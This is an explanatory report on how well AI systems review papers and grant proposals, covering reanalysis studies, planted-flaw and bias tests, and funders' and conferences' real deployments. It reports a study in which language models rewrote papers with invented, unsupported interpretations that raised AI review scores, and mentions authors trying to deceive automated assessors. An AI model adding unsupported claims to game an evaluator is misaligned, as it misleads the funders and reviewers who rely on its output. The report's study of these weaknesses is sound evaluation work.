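An AI system can also check a paper by repeating part of the work. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 180 published studies from psychology, economics and political science. The studies came from SCORE, a project that collects published claims and tests how trustworthy they are. For each study, Claude Opus 4.7 received the paper, one claim from it and a dataset, but not the original code. It was told to write and run its own analysis and not to copy statistics from the paper. It analysed each study five times, starting afresh each time.

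The researchers compared the results using Cohen's *d*, which expresses an effect in standard deviations. If a teaching method raises the average test score from 100 to 105 and the standard deviation is 10, *d* is 0.5. The system produced no usable estimate for 11 studies. The table covers the others, including 82 that human researchers had also reanalysed.

| Reanalysis | Same conclusion as the paper | *d* within 0.05 | *d* within 0.20 |
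|---|---|---|---|
| AI, 169 studies | 80% | 24% | 50% |
| AI, 82 studies | 95% | 40% | 65% |
| Humans, same 82 studies | 83% | 28% | 66% |

The AI system did better on the smaller group mainly because the original data were available for most of those studies. For some of the others, it had only data from a later replication, where the effect may actually differ from the original. The 95% figure is therefore the better guide for a journal that collects its authors' data. Across the full set, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight model GLM-5.1 matched the original conclusion about as often as Opus 4.7.

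The higher agreement does not show that the AI is a better analyst than the humans. The human researchers could choose any defensible method, while the AI's instructions may have kept it closer to the original approach. Its effect sizes correlated at 0.46 with the published ones but only 0.11 with the human reanalysts'. The papers also came out before the models' training ended. Holtdirk and colleagues found no sign that Opus 4.7 had memorized the results, but training on a paper could still have helped it choose a similar analysis.

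A journal would run such checks to find papers whose results do not hold up, so it would be looking for disagreement rather than agreement. When the AI reaches a different conclusion, the original authors or the AI may have made an error, or both analyses may be reasonable. Someone has to find out which, and they can do so because a reanalysis leaves a record. An editor can see which participants the AI excluded, which variables it controlled for and which test it ran, then change one choice at a time until the two results match.

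The study contains a good example of this kind of audit. In nine runs, the AI used a statistical test that produces a sum of ranks, in this case 15, but reported it as a *z*-score, which led to an absurd effect size of about 40,000. The researchers traced the mistake and excluded the runs. If an AI reviewer gives a paper 6 out of 10 when it deserves 8, nobody can trace the mistake in the same way. The written reasons may help, but they do not show how the model arrived at the 6, and running it again may only produce the same score.

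Reanalysis covers much less than a review. It tests whether a result follows from the data, so a study with fabricated data or a badly worded questionnaire could pass. It also does not assess whether the research question was worth asking. But an editor can apply the same principle to an ordinary AI review by checking its most serious criticisms and giving little weight to its overall score. In the air pollution example, the expert refuted the criticism by citing eight lines of the paper.

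## How wording, reputation and planted flaws affect AI scores

An AI score comes with no record of how the model arrived at it, but researchers can test what it depends on by changing one feature of a document, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the scores of the two versions. A good assessor's score should fall if the change makes the project impossible, but the score for the science should not change if one university's name is merely replaced with another.

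Researchers can run these experiments even if experts disagree about how good the original document is, because they only have to know that their change made it worse or made no difference to the science. They must also allow for chance, because a model may score the same document differently on different runs. For *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had six models review ten papers ten times each. For four of the models, the scores of a single paper had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points out of ten, and for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash it was 1.24. A half-point shift on one paper could therefore easily be chance, but an average shift of that size over hundreds of papers is strong evidence that the change affected the scores.

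### Flaws planted in grant proposals

Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, applied this method to six computer science proposals that one UK university submitted to EPSRC. They devised 42 flaws, each meant to weaken a proposal in one respect. One flaw cut a staff member's time on the project from 40% to 1%, and another deleted evidence that an applicant had a particular technical skill. Because the proposals were confidential, they used GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight OpenAI model, as the reviewer.

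The researchers tested three forms of AI review. In a single-pass review, the model read the whole proposal at once. In a section-by-section review, it assessed the scientific plan, the team, the costs and the ethics separately. In a "council", the model played five roles, such as a cost analyst and a methodological sceptic, ranked the resulting reviews and combined them. Three other AI models then judged whether each review had criticised the planted flaw or an obvious consequence of it. The table shows the share of flaws found, counting a vague or partial mention as half.

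| Type of flaw | Single pass | By section | Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the funding call | 36% | 53% | 32% |
| Funding | 27% | 39% | 31% |
| Timeline | 21% | 27% | 14% |
| Impact | 5% | 32% | 4% |
| Competency | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Clarity | 1% | 15% | 3% |
| All flaws | 16% | 29% | 16% |

Reviewing section by section found the most flaws of every type and gave more repeatable scores. Half of the variation in those scores came from differences between the versions of the proposals, compared with 14% for the single pass and 11% for the council. By the usual formula for averaging reviewers, a funder would need three section-by-section runs or 19 single-pass runs to reach a reliability of 0.75.

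The results most relevant to feasibility, those for timeline, funding and competency, are poor. Even the section-by-section review missed almost three-quarters of the timeline flaws, which included tasks given unrealistically little time and milestones in an illogical order. It also missed about six in ten funding flaws and almost nine in ten competency flaws. The better result for alignment is less relevant because the researchers made those changes to the funding call rather than the proposal. Thorne and colleagues suspect that the model had learned in training what such calls normally look like.

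Some of the misses are excusable, because a reviewer who never saw the original proposal may have no reason to suspect that a sentence about an applicant's experience was removed. The section-by-section review may have found more flaws partly because it was harsher, scoring proposals about 1.2 points lower than the others on the six-point scale. A reviewer that complains more will mention more of the planted flaws, and the detection rates aren't adjusted for complaints it would have made about the original proposal anyway. But harshness explains at most part of the difference. In a sample of comments, 48% of those from the section-by-section review were negative, compared with 42% of those from the single pass, which found far fewer flaws.

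The study used a very small sample of six proposals. Its more than 7,000 results come from one small model repeatedly reviewing versions of them, so they provide little evidence about how a leading model would handle a chemistry or history proposal.

### Stronger models and missing information

Stronger models find many more of the errors planted in papers, but they also differ widely from one another. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints in astrophysics and machine learning. Given the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Detailed instructions raised Gemini's figure to 37.3% but hardly changed GPT-5.5's. All the systems also reviewed unaltered copies of the papers, and most had false-positive rates below 10%.

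Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, again GPT-5.5, caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. For one of these, Litvak deleted a paper's statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, which left open the possibility that they had picked the most flattering results.

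Thorne and colleagues' low detection rates therefore probably reflect both the small model they used and the number of flaws they created by deleting text. For funders, the difficulty of detecting omissions is the more lasting concern, because the fatal flaw in a proposal can easily be something missing, such as a control experiment or a person who knows how to run the instrument.

### Reputation

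Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI reviews science*, tested the effect of reputation on 100 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a quarter of which the conference had rejected. They removed everything that identified the authors, then added a sentence to the reviewer's instructions saying that the paper came from either a world-leading laboratory or a small, lesser-known team. On a ten-point scale, the prestigious label raised the scores from Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1 by an average of 0.25 points and the small-team label lowered them by 0.72, a gap of almost one point between identical papers.

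The label's effect may have been exaggerated by its position in the instructions, where a model could treat it as something the organisers want considered, whereas an affiliation on a title page is only background. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, put the affiliations in the papers themselves and found no effect. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, for example, gave average scores of 7.43 with no names, 7.44 with prestigious affiliations and 7.38 with obscure ones. But the two older models in this test barely responded to quality, so they had little scope to respond to reputation. They gave every group of papers an average score between 7 and about 8, including a group that human reviewers had scored at 3.4.

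*Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o-mini, an older model, scored papers lower on quality when they carried less prestigious affiliations. The study used ten papers, attributed to invented authors at Harvard, Stanford or two less prestigious public universities nearby. Quality scores differed in the physical, biological and social sciences, but the effects on recommendations to reject were small and mostly uncertain.

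Reputation also influences human reviewers. Howell and colleagues cite a randomised trial at a leading economics journal, in which hiding authors' identities lowered the acceptance rate for authors from top-ranked institutions. The trial measured acceptances while Wang and colleagues measured scores, so the results cannot show whether people or models are more biased.

An assessor of proposals should take some account of who the applicants are. For example, if they have already built a battery cell similar to the one they propose, that is good evidence that they can do the work. The fame of their university is much weaker evidence. A useful test for funders would vary the applicants' past work and their university separately to see how each affects the AI's score.

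### Cautious wording

Wang and colleagues also reworded the main claims in the same 100 papers. Cautious wording lowered scores by 0.39 points on average, neutral wording made no clear difference, and bold wording did not raise scores. GPT-5.1's scores fell almost as much with bold wording (0.24) as with cautious wording (0.26), so the clearest evidence of a penalty specifically for caution comes from Gemini 2.5, whose scores fell by 0.10 with bold wording and 0.52 with cautious wording.

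Macharla Vasu and colleagues found the same preference in newer models. They had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a cautious version of each of 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, with instructions to leave the science unchanged. All six reviewing models favoured the confident versions. With an acceptance threshold of 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted the confident version but rejected the cautious one for 21% of the papers, and done the reverse for 2.8%. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 5.6% and 1.0%. Wording typical of non-native English writers made little difference to the scores.

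Of the six models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the strongest preference for confident wording, but its scores also matched human reviewers' scores most closely. By the researchers' measure, it agreed with the reviewers more than they agreed with one another. A funder that chose among these models by comparing their scores with past reviews would have picked the one most influenced by confident wording.

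The cautious versions were far more hedged than normal scientific writing, with 13.6 hedging words per thousand compared with 1.5 in the originals, so ordinary caution probably lowers scores less. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which covers 120 papers, modest claims of novelty also lowered scores by 0.35 points on average, and narrower claims about where the results apply lowered them by 0.29. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), three AI reviewers gave lower ratings to papers that disclosed that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, but the researchers found no penalty when AI had only assisted.

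Uncertainty is normal in a proposal because nobody has done the work yet. Suppose two teams propose the same electrolyte and present the same pilot data. One writes that the material will reach the target conductivity, and the other writes that it should, unless resistance between the crystal grains turns out to be higher in larger samples. The more cautious proposal gives the funder better information about feasibility because it names the most likely point of failure. If the model gives it a lower score, the funder is rewarding applicants who leave out the risks.

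Even a small penalty can matter because AI scores for proposals are close together. In the wording experiment, Gemma 3 27B, the model that best matched UK reviewers, scored the cautious papers about 0.5 points lower than the confident ones. This would be about 0.28 points on the UK councils' narrower six-point scale. The standard deviation of Gemma's scores in the larger ESRC call was only 0.25, so a drop of that size would move a proposal from the middle of the ranking to about the lowest seventh. The true effect on proposals could well be smaller, since this calculation uses a result from papers with unusually heavy hedging.

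### Rewriting by a language model

Authors may be able to raise a paper's AI review scores by having a language model reword it. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, tested this on 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. A model received each paper with an AI review of it and rewrote the paper in one step, for about 25 cents. AI scores rose by an average of 0.45 on a ten-point scale across 24 combinations of prompts, rewriting models and reviewing models, although nobody ran any new experiments.

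Baumann and colleagues found that most of the rewriting model's changes were stylistic, and that the more substantial ones were mostly invented interpretations that the experiments did not support. Unsupported interpretations make a paper worse, so they should not raise its score. Clearer writing does deserve some credit, and the model may have dealt sensibly with some of the criticisms in the review. The rewrites contained more hedging words, such as "may" and "suggests", as well as more emphatic ones, such as "strong" and "robust", so avoiding cautious words cannot fully explain the higher scores.

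Rewriting a paper does not always raise its AI score much. When Li and colleagues had models improve several aspects of a paper's presentation at once, rewrites by Claude Opus 4.8 raised AI scores by 0.38 points on average, while those by GPT-5.5 raised them by only 0.03. Some authors go further and try to deceive automated assessors, which most conferences forbid.

### Remedies and their limits

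Hiding identities is a simple way to reduce prestige bias, but a model may still recognise the work. GPT-4o-mini identified who wrote six of the ten papers in Howell and colleagues' study without seeing their names, because earlier versions or press coverage had entered its training data. The researchers had to reword the titles and abstracts to prevent this. An unpublished proposal is harder to recognise, though it often describes the team's previous work. A funder could have the model assess the scientific plan without names and have people judge the team's competence, especially as the AI reviewers found few of the competency flaws.

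Reviewing by section costs more. In Thorne and colleagues' test, it processed nearly twice as much text as a single pass at the highest reasoning setting. It can also hide contradictions between sections. The model did not see the staff costs when it assessed the scientific plan, so it could not have noticed if a plan needed a full-time chemist but the budget paid for one day a week. A separate check comparing the plan, staff and budget would cover this gap.

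Better instructions seem to help models find errors more than they reduce the effect of wording on scores. In Alharbi's test, asking the models to check claims against the results and figures raised the share of planted errors they found from 12.1% to 22.2%. Li and colleagues told their AI reviewers to demand concrete evidence for high ratings and not to reward presentation for its own sake. Scores fell by 1.36 points on average, but changes in wording still affected them about as much as before.

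Before adopting an AI assessor, a funder can test it on old proposals. It could make three altered copies of each proposal: one with a fatal flaw, one with more cautious wording and one attributed to a different university. If the flaw lowers the average score by 0.3 points and the cautious wording lowers it by 0.4, the model responds more to tone than to feasibility. The model's reviews of the unaltered proposals would show how often it raises false alarms.

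The number of proposals needed depends on how much the model's scores vary between runs. If the standard deviation is 0.5, about 50 proposals are enough to estimate an average shift to within 0.2 points, provided the change affects all the proposals similarly. Gemini 3.5 Flash's standard deviation is 1.24, so the funder would need about 300 proposals, or several runs on each of a smaller number.

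Planted flaws may differ from the problems that make real projects fail. The flaws in Litvak's first set were so obvious that the models found almost all of them, and nobody knows how common each kind of error is in real papers. A funder should therefore include flaws from its own failed projects among those it plants, such as a supplier that could not deliver or a recruitment target that no team could have met.

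## Where funders, conferences and journals already use AI assessment

Much of the AI that funders and publishers already use finds reviewers or runs routine checks on papers, and does not judge the science. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) lists funders in China, Russia, Canada and Norway that use AI to find suitable reviewers, and Nagarajappa and colleagues add the Swiss National Science Foundation. Some publishers' tools run checks that a paper can pass even if it reports an impossible result. Frontiers' AIRA checks papers for plagiarism, altered images and conflicts of interest before peer review. Editorial Manager, a system that journals use to handle submissions, offers a "research quality" check that in practice looks for items such as a funding statement.

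A few organisations go further and let AI influence which work people read, fund or publish.

### La Caixa's triage of biomedical proposals

The Spanish foundation La Caixa has published the most complete record of using AI assessment. Its health research call receives 500 to 700 proposals a year from Spain and Portugal and funds about 5% to 7%. Around 200 outside experts score the proposals from 1 to 8, and about 80 applicants go on to interviews. The foundation wanted to spare these experts the weakest proposals.

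La Caixa's system uses three small language models that specialise in biomedical text and classify documents rather than write reviews. La Caixa trained them on the full text of past proposals and their reviewers' scores to predict whether a new proposal belongs in the bottom, middle or top group. In 2023 the bottom group meant a score below 5.54. The system flags a proposal only if all three models put it in that group. Two former selection committee members then read each flagged proposal, and it goes to full review if either has a reasonable doubt.

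The "la Caixa" Foundation's models learn what low-scoring proposals looked like, whatever the reason for the low score, so a flag is not a judgement of feasibility. In the foundation's *Rules for Participation* for 2025, the feasibility and rigour of the methods are only part of a criterion that carries 20% of the score. The foundation warned its checkers that the models could flag a good proposal just because it was unlike earlier ones.

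In 2022 the foundation ran the system in the background while every proposal went through the normal process, so it could see what happened to the proposals the system would have removed. The next year it used the system in the actual selection process.

| Round | Proposals | Flagged by all three models | Put back by checkers | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86, on paper only |
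| 2023 (live) | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 |

At the call's usual success rate, 116 randomly chosen proposals would have included six to eight grant winners. The 116 that the models flagged included one, so the flags helped predict what reviewers and panels would decide. But one case is too few to give a reliable error rate. With roughly 30 funded projects in the round, the true share of winners that the models would flag could be anywhere from almost zero to one in six.

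The human check did less well. None of the 30 proposals that the checkers put back in 2022 reached the interviews, and both checkers agreed to discard the flagged proposal that went on to win a grant. Of the 35 they put back in 2023, one reached the interviews and none won funding. It seems that most flags were right by the panel's standards and that the checkers could not identify the exception. This gives little support to the view of Carbonell Cortés and colleagues that the results highlight how important the checkers are.

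The reduction in reviewing work was also modest. If each of the 63 proposals removed in 2023 would have needed three or four expert reviews, as under the 2025 rules, La Caixa avoided between 189 and 252 reviews but needed 196 quick checks to do so. Many of the checkers doubted this was worthwhile, and some suggested drawing lots among the proposals that passed the first screening. The foundation declined, partly because about 30% of the proposals that reach its reviewers are still immature. It also expects screening to reduce reviewing work more for larger funders.

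Nobody knows whether any of the 63 proposals removed in 2023 would have won a grant. La Caixa retrains the models every year and planned to count the removed proposals as examples of the bottom group, even though no reviewer had scored them. If the models and checkers wrongly reject an unusual kind of project one year, the models could become more likely to flag that kind the next. La Caixa could instead send a random sample of removed proposals to full review each year and train the models on the reviewers' scores.

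The "la Caixa" Foundation's own staff and two companies that supplied the system wrote the evaluation, and the results published since then are limited. Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal* reports that 122 of 714 applications were flagged in the 2025 round. The foundation's *Results of the Call* for 2026 lists 800 proposals submitted and 721 evaluated, but the 79 that were not evaluated may include some that broke formal rules.

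### Imperial's search for overlooked climate research

Imperial College London has used AI to look for candidates rather than to reject them. Its Climate Solutions Catalyst searches published papers for work that could help cut emissions, then invites the researchers to apply for support. The first search was for green catalysis, which includes ways of making chemicals from renewable or waste materials.

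*Unearthing the soul of climate innovation* (Quilodrán-Casas, 2025) describes how a team used AI to help shortlist research papers. The team downloaded 10,000 abstracts from 13 UK universities, of which about 7,000 passed basic filters, such as having a lead author at one of the universities. A classifier trained on labelled examples then picked out papers that proposed an original technical solution. A language model answered set questions about each of these, including how mature the technology was and whether UK industry could use it, and a formula turned the answers into a ranking. Meanwhile, a colleague, Chris Waite, reviewed the papers himself. The 83 papers in both the algorithm's top 160 and Waite's became the shortlist, from which the team found 50 researchers it could contact. *Lessons learned* (Alhadeff and Waite, 2026) reports that experts assessed the resulting applications and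 three teams received £35,000 each.

Nearly half of the papers on each list were missing from the other. The language model also wrote plain-language summaries to help the team judge the papers, so Waite's choices may not have been fully independent, and the real disagreement may have been larger. The team dropped the 77 papers that only the algorithm chose and the 77 that only Waite chose, so the project cannot show whose judgement was better.

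Errors matter less in a search like this than in triage. An applicant whose proposal is wrongly removed by La Caixa's system loses a chance they had worked for, whereas a chemist whom Imperial's tool overlooks can still apply for the same grants as before. Alhadeff and Waite say the search found promising researchers, many outside the usual centres, who had never tried to commercialise their work and would probably not have answered an open call. They also say that checking the shortlist manually is essential. All three chosen projects were at the earliest stages of development, so it is too early to say whether they are feasible.

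### Estonia's trial on old proposals

The Estonian Research Council began a more cautious test in November 2026. It is comparing AI and expert assessments of projects that have already been evaluated, so nobody's funding depends on the result. The council's director, Kristiina Tõnnisson, told ERR News that the council uses only projects whose leaders had asked their teams for objections and received none. The council considered building its own system but found that tools built for Estonia did considerably worse than large language models, so it runs those on a couple of closed platforms. It hopes for its first conclusions before Christmas.

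Mari Moora, the University of Tartu vice-rector who had asked where the applications would be processed, did not oppose testing as such, but she raised several other objections. She asked what task the AI would perform, how the council would judge the experiment, and whether risky or unconventional ideas would get a fair assessment in every field. She also asked who would be responsible for an AI assessment and how an applicant could challenge it. She warned that researchers might start writing for the algorithm instead of for experts.

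Tõnnisson replied that the experiment is meant to answer such questions. In ERR's *Prorektor*, she called the current phase a test of testing and said the council had not yet decided anything.

This answers some of the objections well. The council can use old proposals to check whether a model marks down a particular field or an unusual method, at least among teams willing to take part. But it can't use them to learn how applicants would change their writing if they knew an AI would read it, or how experts would react to an AI score, because the proposals were written and reviewed before the AI was involved. The council also has to decide what would count as success before it sees the results. A UK project may help establish how panels react. KMi's *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat* describes plans to simulate panels with real funded and unfunded applications,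 and to measure the effect of AI on consistency, speed and workload.

### Official AI reviews and feedback at conferences

AI conferences have moved faster than funders. In an official trial, AAAI 2026 provided reviews written entirely by AI alongside the human ones. Baumann and colleagues report that survey respondents preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including technical accuracy and raising points that nobody had considered. Respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues and make technical errors. Both can be true, because a reviewer who makes more technical criticisms can make more good ones and more bad ones. The trial's organisers concluded that AI and human reviews complement each other and are not interchangeable.

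ICLR 2025 used AI differently in a randomised study of more than 20,000 reviews. The AI commented on the human reviewer's report, and the reviewer could revise the report or ignore the advice. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% updated their reviews. This suggests that many found the advice useful, but it doesn't show whether the reviews improved. An advantage of this design is that reviewers form their own opinion of the paper before they see anything from the AI.

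In a survey that Baumann and colleagues cite, 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI-generated reviews. In 2026, ICLR nevertheless used language models to screen papers before review. Conferences rarely disclose such screening publicly.

### How many ICLR reviews AI wrote

Reviewers also use AI outside official trials. The best-known estimate is that AI fully generated 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, or 15,899 out of 75,800. Emi, of the AI-detection company Pangram, produced this estimate by running the reviews through EditLens, a classifier that estimates from a text's wording how much of it AI wrote. The 21% excludes reviews that EditLens labelled as human writing with AI help, so the share involving some use of AI must be higher.

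The classifier makes two kinds of error, which push the estimate in opposite directions. Let *d* be the share of AI-written reviews that it detects and *f* the share of other reviews that it wrongly labels as AI-written. If it labels 21% of all reviews as AI-written, the true share is

(0.21 - *f*) / (*d* - *f*).

With *d* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.05, the true share would be about 19%. With *d* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.01, it would be about 29%. These error rates are illustrative, but they show that the overall figure would hold up under fairly large errors. An accusation against an individual reviewer is much less reliable. Even if the classifier wrongly labelled just 1% of the roughly 60,000 other reviews, about 600 people would be falsely accused.

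A review's wording also can't show whether the reviewer or a model assessed the paper. A reviewer who read the paper carefully, made notes and asked a model to write them up could get the same label as one who uploaded the paper and pasted the model's answer.

Baumann and colleagues used the labels to compare scores on 8,015 papers that had at least one human review and one AI review. The average human score separated accepted from rejected papers with a discrimination of 0.82, against 0.71 for the average AI score. Part of this gap probably arises because the human averages included more scores. ICLR papers had about four reviews each, so the human figure would often have been an average of two or three scores and the AI figure a single score. The decision-makers could also read all the reviews, and may have given less weight to those that looked machine-written.

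### Bans and the reasons behind them

By 2024, according to Carbonell Cortés and colleagues, NIH and the Australian Research Council had prohibited reviewers from using generative AI to analyse proposals or write reviews, citing breaches of confidentiality, factual errors and bias. A group of UK research funders likewise wanted generative AI kept out of peer review, but would consider other uses if people acknowledged them.

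These reasons call for different remedies. A secure system, like the offline one that UKRI provided for its applications, addresses worries about confidentiality. A more accurate model doesn't, because an applicant's unpublished idea still goes to an outside company. If the worry is accuracy, the funder needs evidence that the model's assessments are good enough for the task, however secure the system is.

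The two aims can also conflict. UKRI could not use the leading commercial models in its secure system, and a funder that uses them must trust the supplier's promises about what happens to the text. Estonia's council accepted that trade-off when it chose large language models over a system of its own.

ICML 2026, another leading AI conference, let authors choose whether their reviewers could use language models to understand the paper and polish the review, or could not use them at all. To enforce the stricter option, the organisers put hidden watermarks in the PDFs that could reveal if a reviewer had given the file to a model. They flagged about 1% of all reviews as breaking a rule the reviewers had explicitly accepted, and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, without review.

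Baumann and colleagues seem to overstate the problem when they call the policy impossible to enforce, since it has led to 497 rejections. But a watermark misses anyone who retypes a passage or describes the paper in their own words, so 1% is probably an undercount. Watermarks have an advantage over classifiers that judge the wording, because a person can write in a style that resembles a model's, while a hidden signal from the PDF is direct evidence that the file went through a model.

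### When the checker sees the AI verdict first

La Caixa, like many organisations that use AI assessment, promises that people make the final decision. The protection this gives depends on whether those people would have reached the same decision without the AI.

Suppose La Caixa's models wrongly flag a good proposal, and two people check it. If each checker would have an 80% chance of reasonable doubt about removing it when unaware of the flag, neither would have such doubt 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), and the proposal would be removed. If knowing about the flag cuts each checker's chance of doubt to 50%, the proposal would be removed 25% of the time, about six times as often.

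La Caixa's trial provides weak evidence that this happens. The foundation added 13 proposals that no model had flagged to the checkers' pile, and told the checkers that the pile included some unflagged proposals. They agreed to discard one of the 13, which later won a grant. Seeing it among suspected rejects may have biased them against it. They may also have missed its value because they read quickly and it was unlike the projects that usually succeed. Nobody read the same 13 proposals in a neutral pile, so the trial can't separate these explanations.

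The checkers said afterwards that knowing a proposal had been flagged might stop them from reading it neutrally. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues agree that checkers have an incentive to go along with the algorithm, because they then don't have to justify a decision. But the foundation chose not to hide the flags, arguing that without them each checker would have to do a full review and there would be no saving. It relies instead on telling checkers that passing a weak proposal does far less harm than discarding a strong one. Checkers put back 26% of flagged proposals in the trial and 36% in the live round, though the proposals were different.

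Stanford Impact Labs used the reverse order in its own test, running its selection as usual and then showing AI reports to the key decision-makers before the final shortlisting. The reports included considerations that the human reviewers had not flagged, and they informed some marginal decisions. This order protects the reviewers' independence, as the ICLR feedback trial did, but it cannot save them work they have already done. A funder that wants to save time has to use the AI first, so it needs to measure how much the AI's verdict sways the people who check it. It could give the same flagged proposals to two groups of checkers, tell only one group about the flags, and compare how many proposals each group puts back into the competition.

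### What an applicant needs to contest a decision

European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues cite this right as a reason for La Caixa's human check. But the check gives the applicant no way to point out a mistake, and they name the lack of an appeal as their major concern. They argue that applicants need an appeal more here than in ordinary peer review, because the checkers read each proposal only superficially and have a reason to agree with the model.

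The foundation has not followed this advice. Under its 2025 rules, dismissed applicants will receive an email and "No redress or appeal procedure will be admitted." The ban on appeals also covers decisions by its human reviewers and panels. At that time, a dismissed applicant could still lead a proposal the following year. Under "la Caixa" Foundation's *2027 Call* (2026), anyone whose proposal fails the content check cannot lead one in the next round, so a false rejection can now keep a project leader out of two rounds. The page describes this check without mentioning AI. Previously, the penalty applied only to proposals that scored badly in full peer review.

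In the 2022 trial, the panel eventually funded a proposal that the models had flagged and two checkers had discarded. Expert reviewers had been divided over it because its impact seemed too local. If the system had been live, the applicant would have needed to know that a model had flagged the proposal and what the checkers had held against it before they could respond. An applicant can answer a written objection that the impact is too local, for example by showing that the same disease affects other regions, but has no comparable way to answer a finding that the text resembles earlier proposals with low scores.

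La Caixa's tool gives a partial explanation of its scores. It scores each section separately, then scores the whole text with one section left out at a time. In one published example, the score improved without the section on ethical and social issues. An applicant can see from this which section lowered the score, but not whether the problem is a poor ethics plan or unfamiliar wording. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues regard this as the system's main limitation.

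The applicant would also need someone who can reverse the decision, preferably after reading the whole proposal without having seen the flag. An appeal that succeeds after the money has been awarded is of little use, but La Caixa's calendar leaves time for an earlier one. The content check for the 2027 call ends in December and expert review runs from January to April, so a proposal reinstated on appeal could join those under review. Even if all 63 applicants removed in 2023 had appealed, the foundation would have needed only 63 more readings.

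Public funders may face formal challenges to AI-assisted decisions. Moora asked how anyone could show in administrative proceedings that such a decision contained an error of judgement. At a minimum, the funder would have to keep the exact text given to the model, the model's version and output, and a record of what the human assessors saw before they decided. Rerunning the assessment later may not be enough, because a commercial supplier can change or withdraw the model.

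Even when records are kept, it can be unclear who must answer for the decision. Akhil Bhardwaj of the University of Bath argues in Times Higher Education that once an editor relies on an AI score, it becomes hard to say where human responsibility ends, and the editor, publisher and supplier can each deny responsibility. One remedy is for a named person to sign the reasons for each rejection and reply to the applicant's objections. King and Worthington's proposed process for journals would partly achieve this, since authors would submit their reply to the AI review along with the paper.

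## How shared AI judgements could change which research gets done

An appeal can correct a funding decision only if someone can show that the decision was wrong, and for most rejected projects nobody finds out whether it was. Errors in AI judgements could change what scientists study if they stay hidden, if many funders share them, if researchers plan their work around them, or if new models learn them from old ones. So far, support for this comes mostly from theory and small experiments.

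### Rejected projects that nobody carries out

A bank learns whether an applicant would have repaid a loan only if it makes the loan. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) calls this the problem of selective labels. Research funders have the same problem because many rejected projects never go ahead, though some do with other money. Decullier, Huot and Chapuis (2014), in *Fate of Protocols Submitted to a French National Funding Scheme*, followed up 366 clinical projects, funded and unfunded, and found that researchers had started 185 of them. Funded projects presumably start more often, so probably fewer than half of the unfunded ones did.

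Applicants seem more likely to give up after an early rejection. NIH panels discuss only the applications that do well in a first reading. According to *Downstream funding success of early career researchers for resubmitted versus new applications*, 81% of first-time applicants resubmitted an unfunded application if a panel had discussed it, but only 41% did if no panel had. Fewer than a third of the second group eventually won a grant for the same project. Undiscussed applications were weaker on average, so many of these applicants were probably right to stop. But *To Apply or Not to Apply* argues that repeated failure often ends a line of research, and that much of this research is indistinguishable in quality from work that gets funded.

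A funder has no results for the projects it rejects, so a poor AI assessor can look good. Suppose an AI passes 400 of 1,000 proposals, the funder pays for all 400, and 300 succeed. The funder records a 75% success rate regardless of how many of the 600 rejected projects would also have worked. If 270 would have worked, the AI passed only 300 of the 570 good projects, or 53%. If only 30 would have worked, it passed 91%.

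Training the next version of the AI on those records can preserve its mistakes. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which a model accepts only applicants with a certain feature, all of whom succeed. The records contain no results for the rejected applicants, so they cannot show whether the model was wrong to reject them. La Caixa's plan to count its removed proposals as low-scoring examples goes further, because it treats the models' judgement as if it were a result.

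### When several funders make the same mistake

An applicant can take a rejected proposal to another funder, but this helps only if the second funder doesn't make the same mistake. If four funders each wrongly reject 30% of good proposals and their errors are independent, the chance that all four reject the same good proposal is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. If they all use the same model and it always gives the same answer, the chance is 30%.

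Errors that AI models only partly share can also do a lot of damage. Suppose four funders use different models, and each model rejects 30% of good proposals. Half of those are the same 15% that every model rejects, and the model rejects the rest independently. About 15% of good proposals would then fail at all four funders, and adding more funders would hardly reduce that share. If the errors were fully independent, only 0.8% would fail at all four. That figure is too optimistic for human panels, whose errors are also partly shared because their members read the same journals and follow the same fashions.

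*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that different models make similar mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. The researchers also had models rank real CVs for up to 20 simulated employers, each of which interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, 0.3% would get no interviews (0.75²⁰). When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none.

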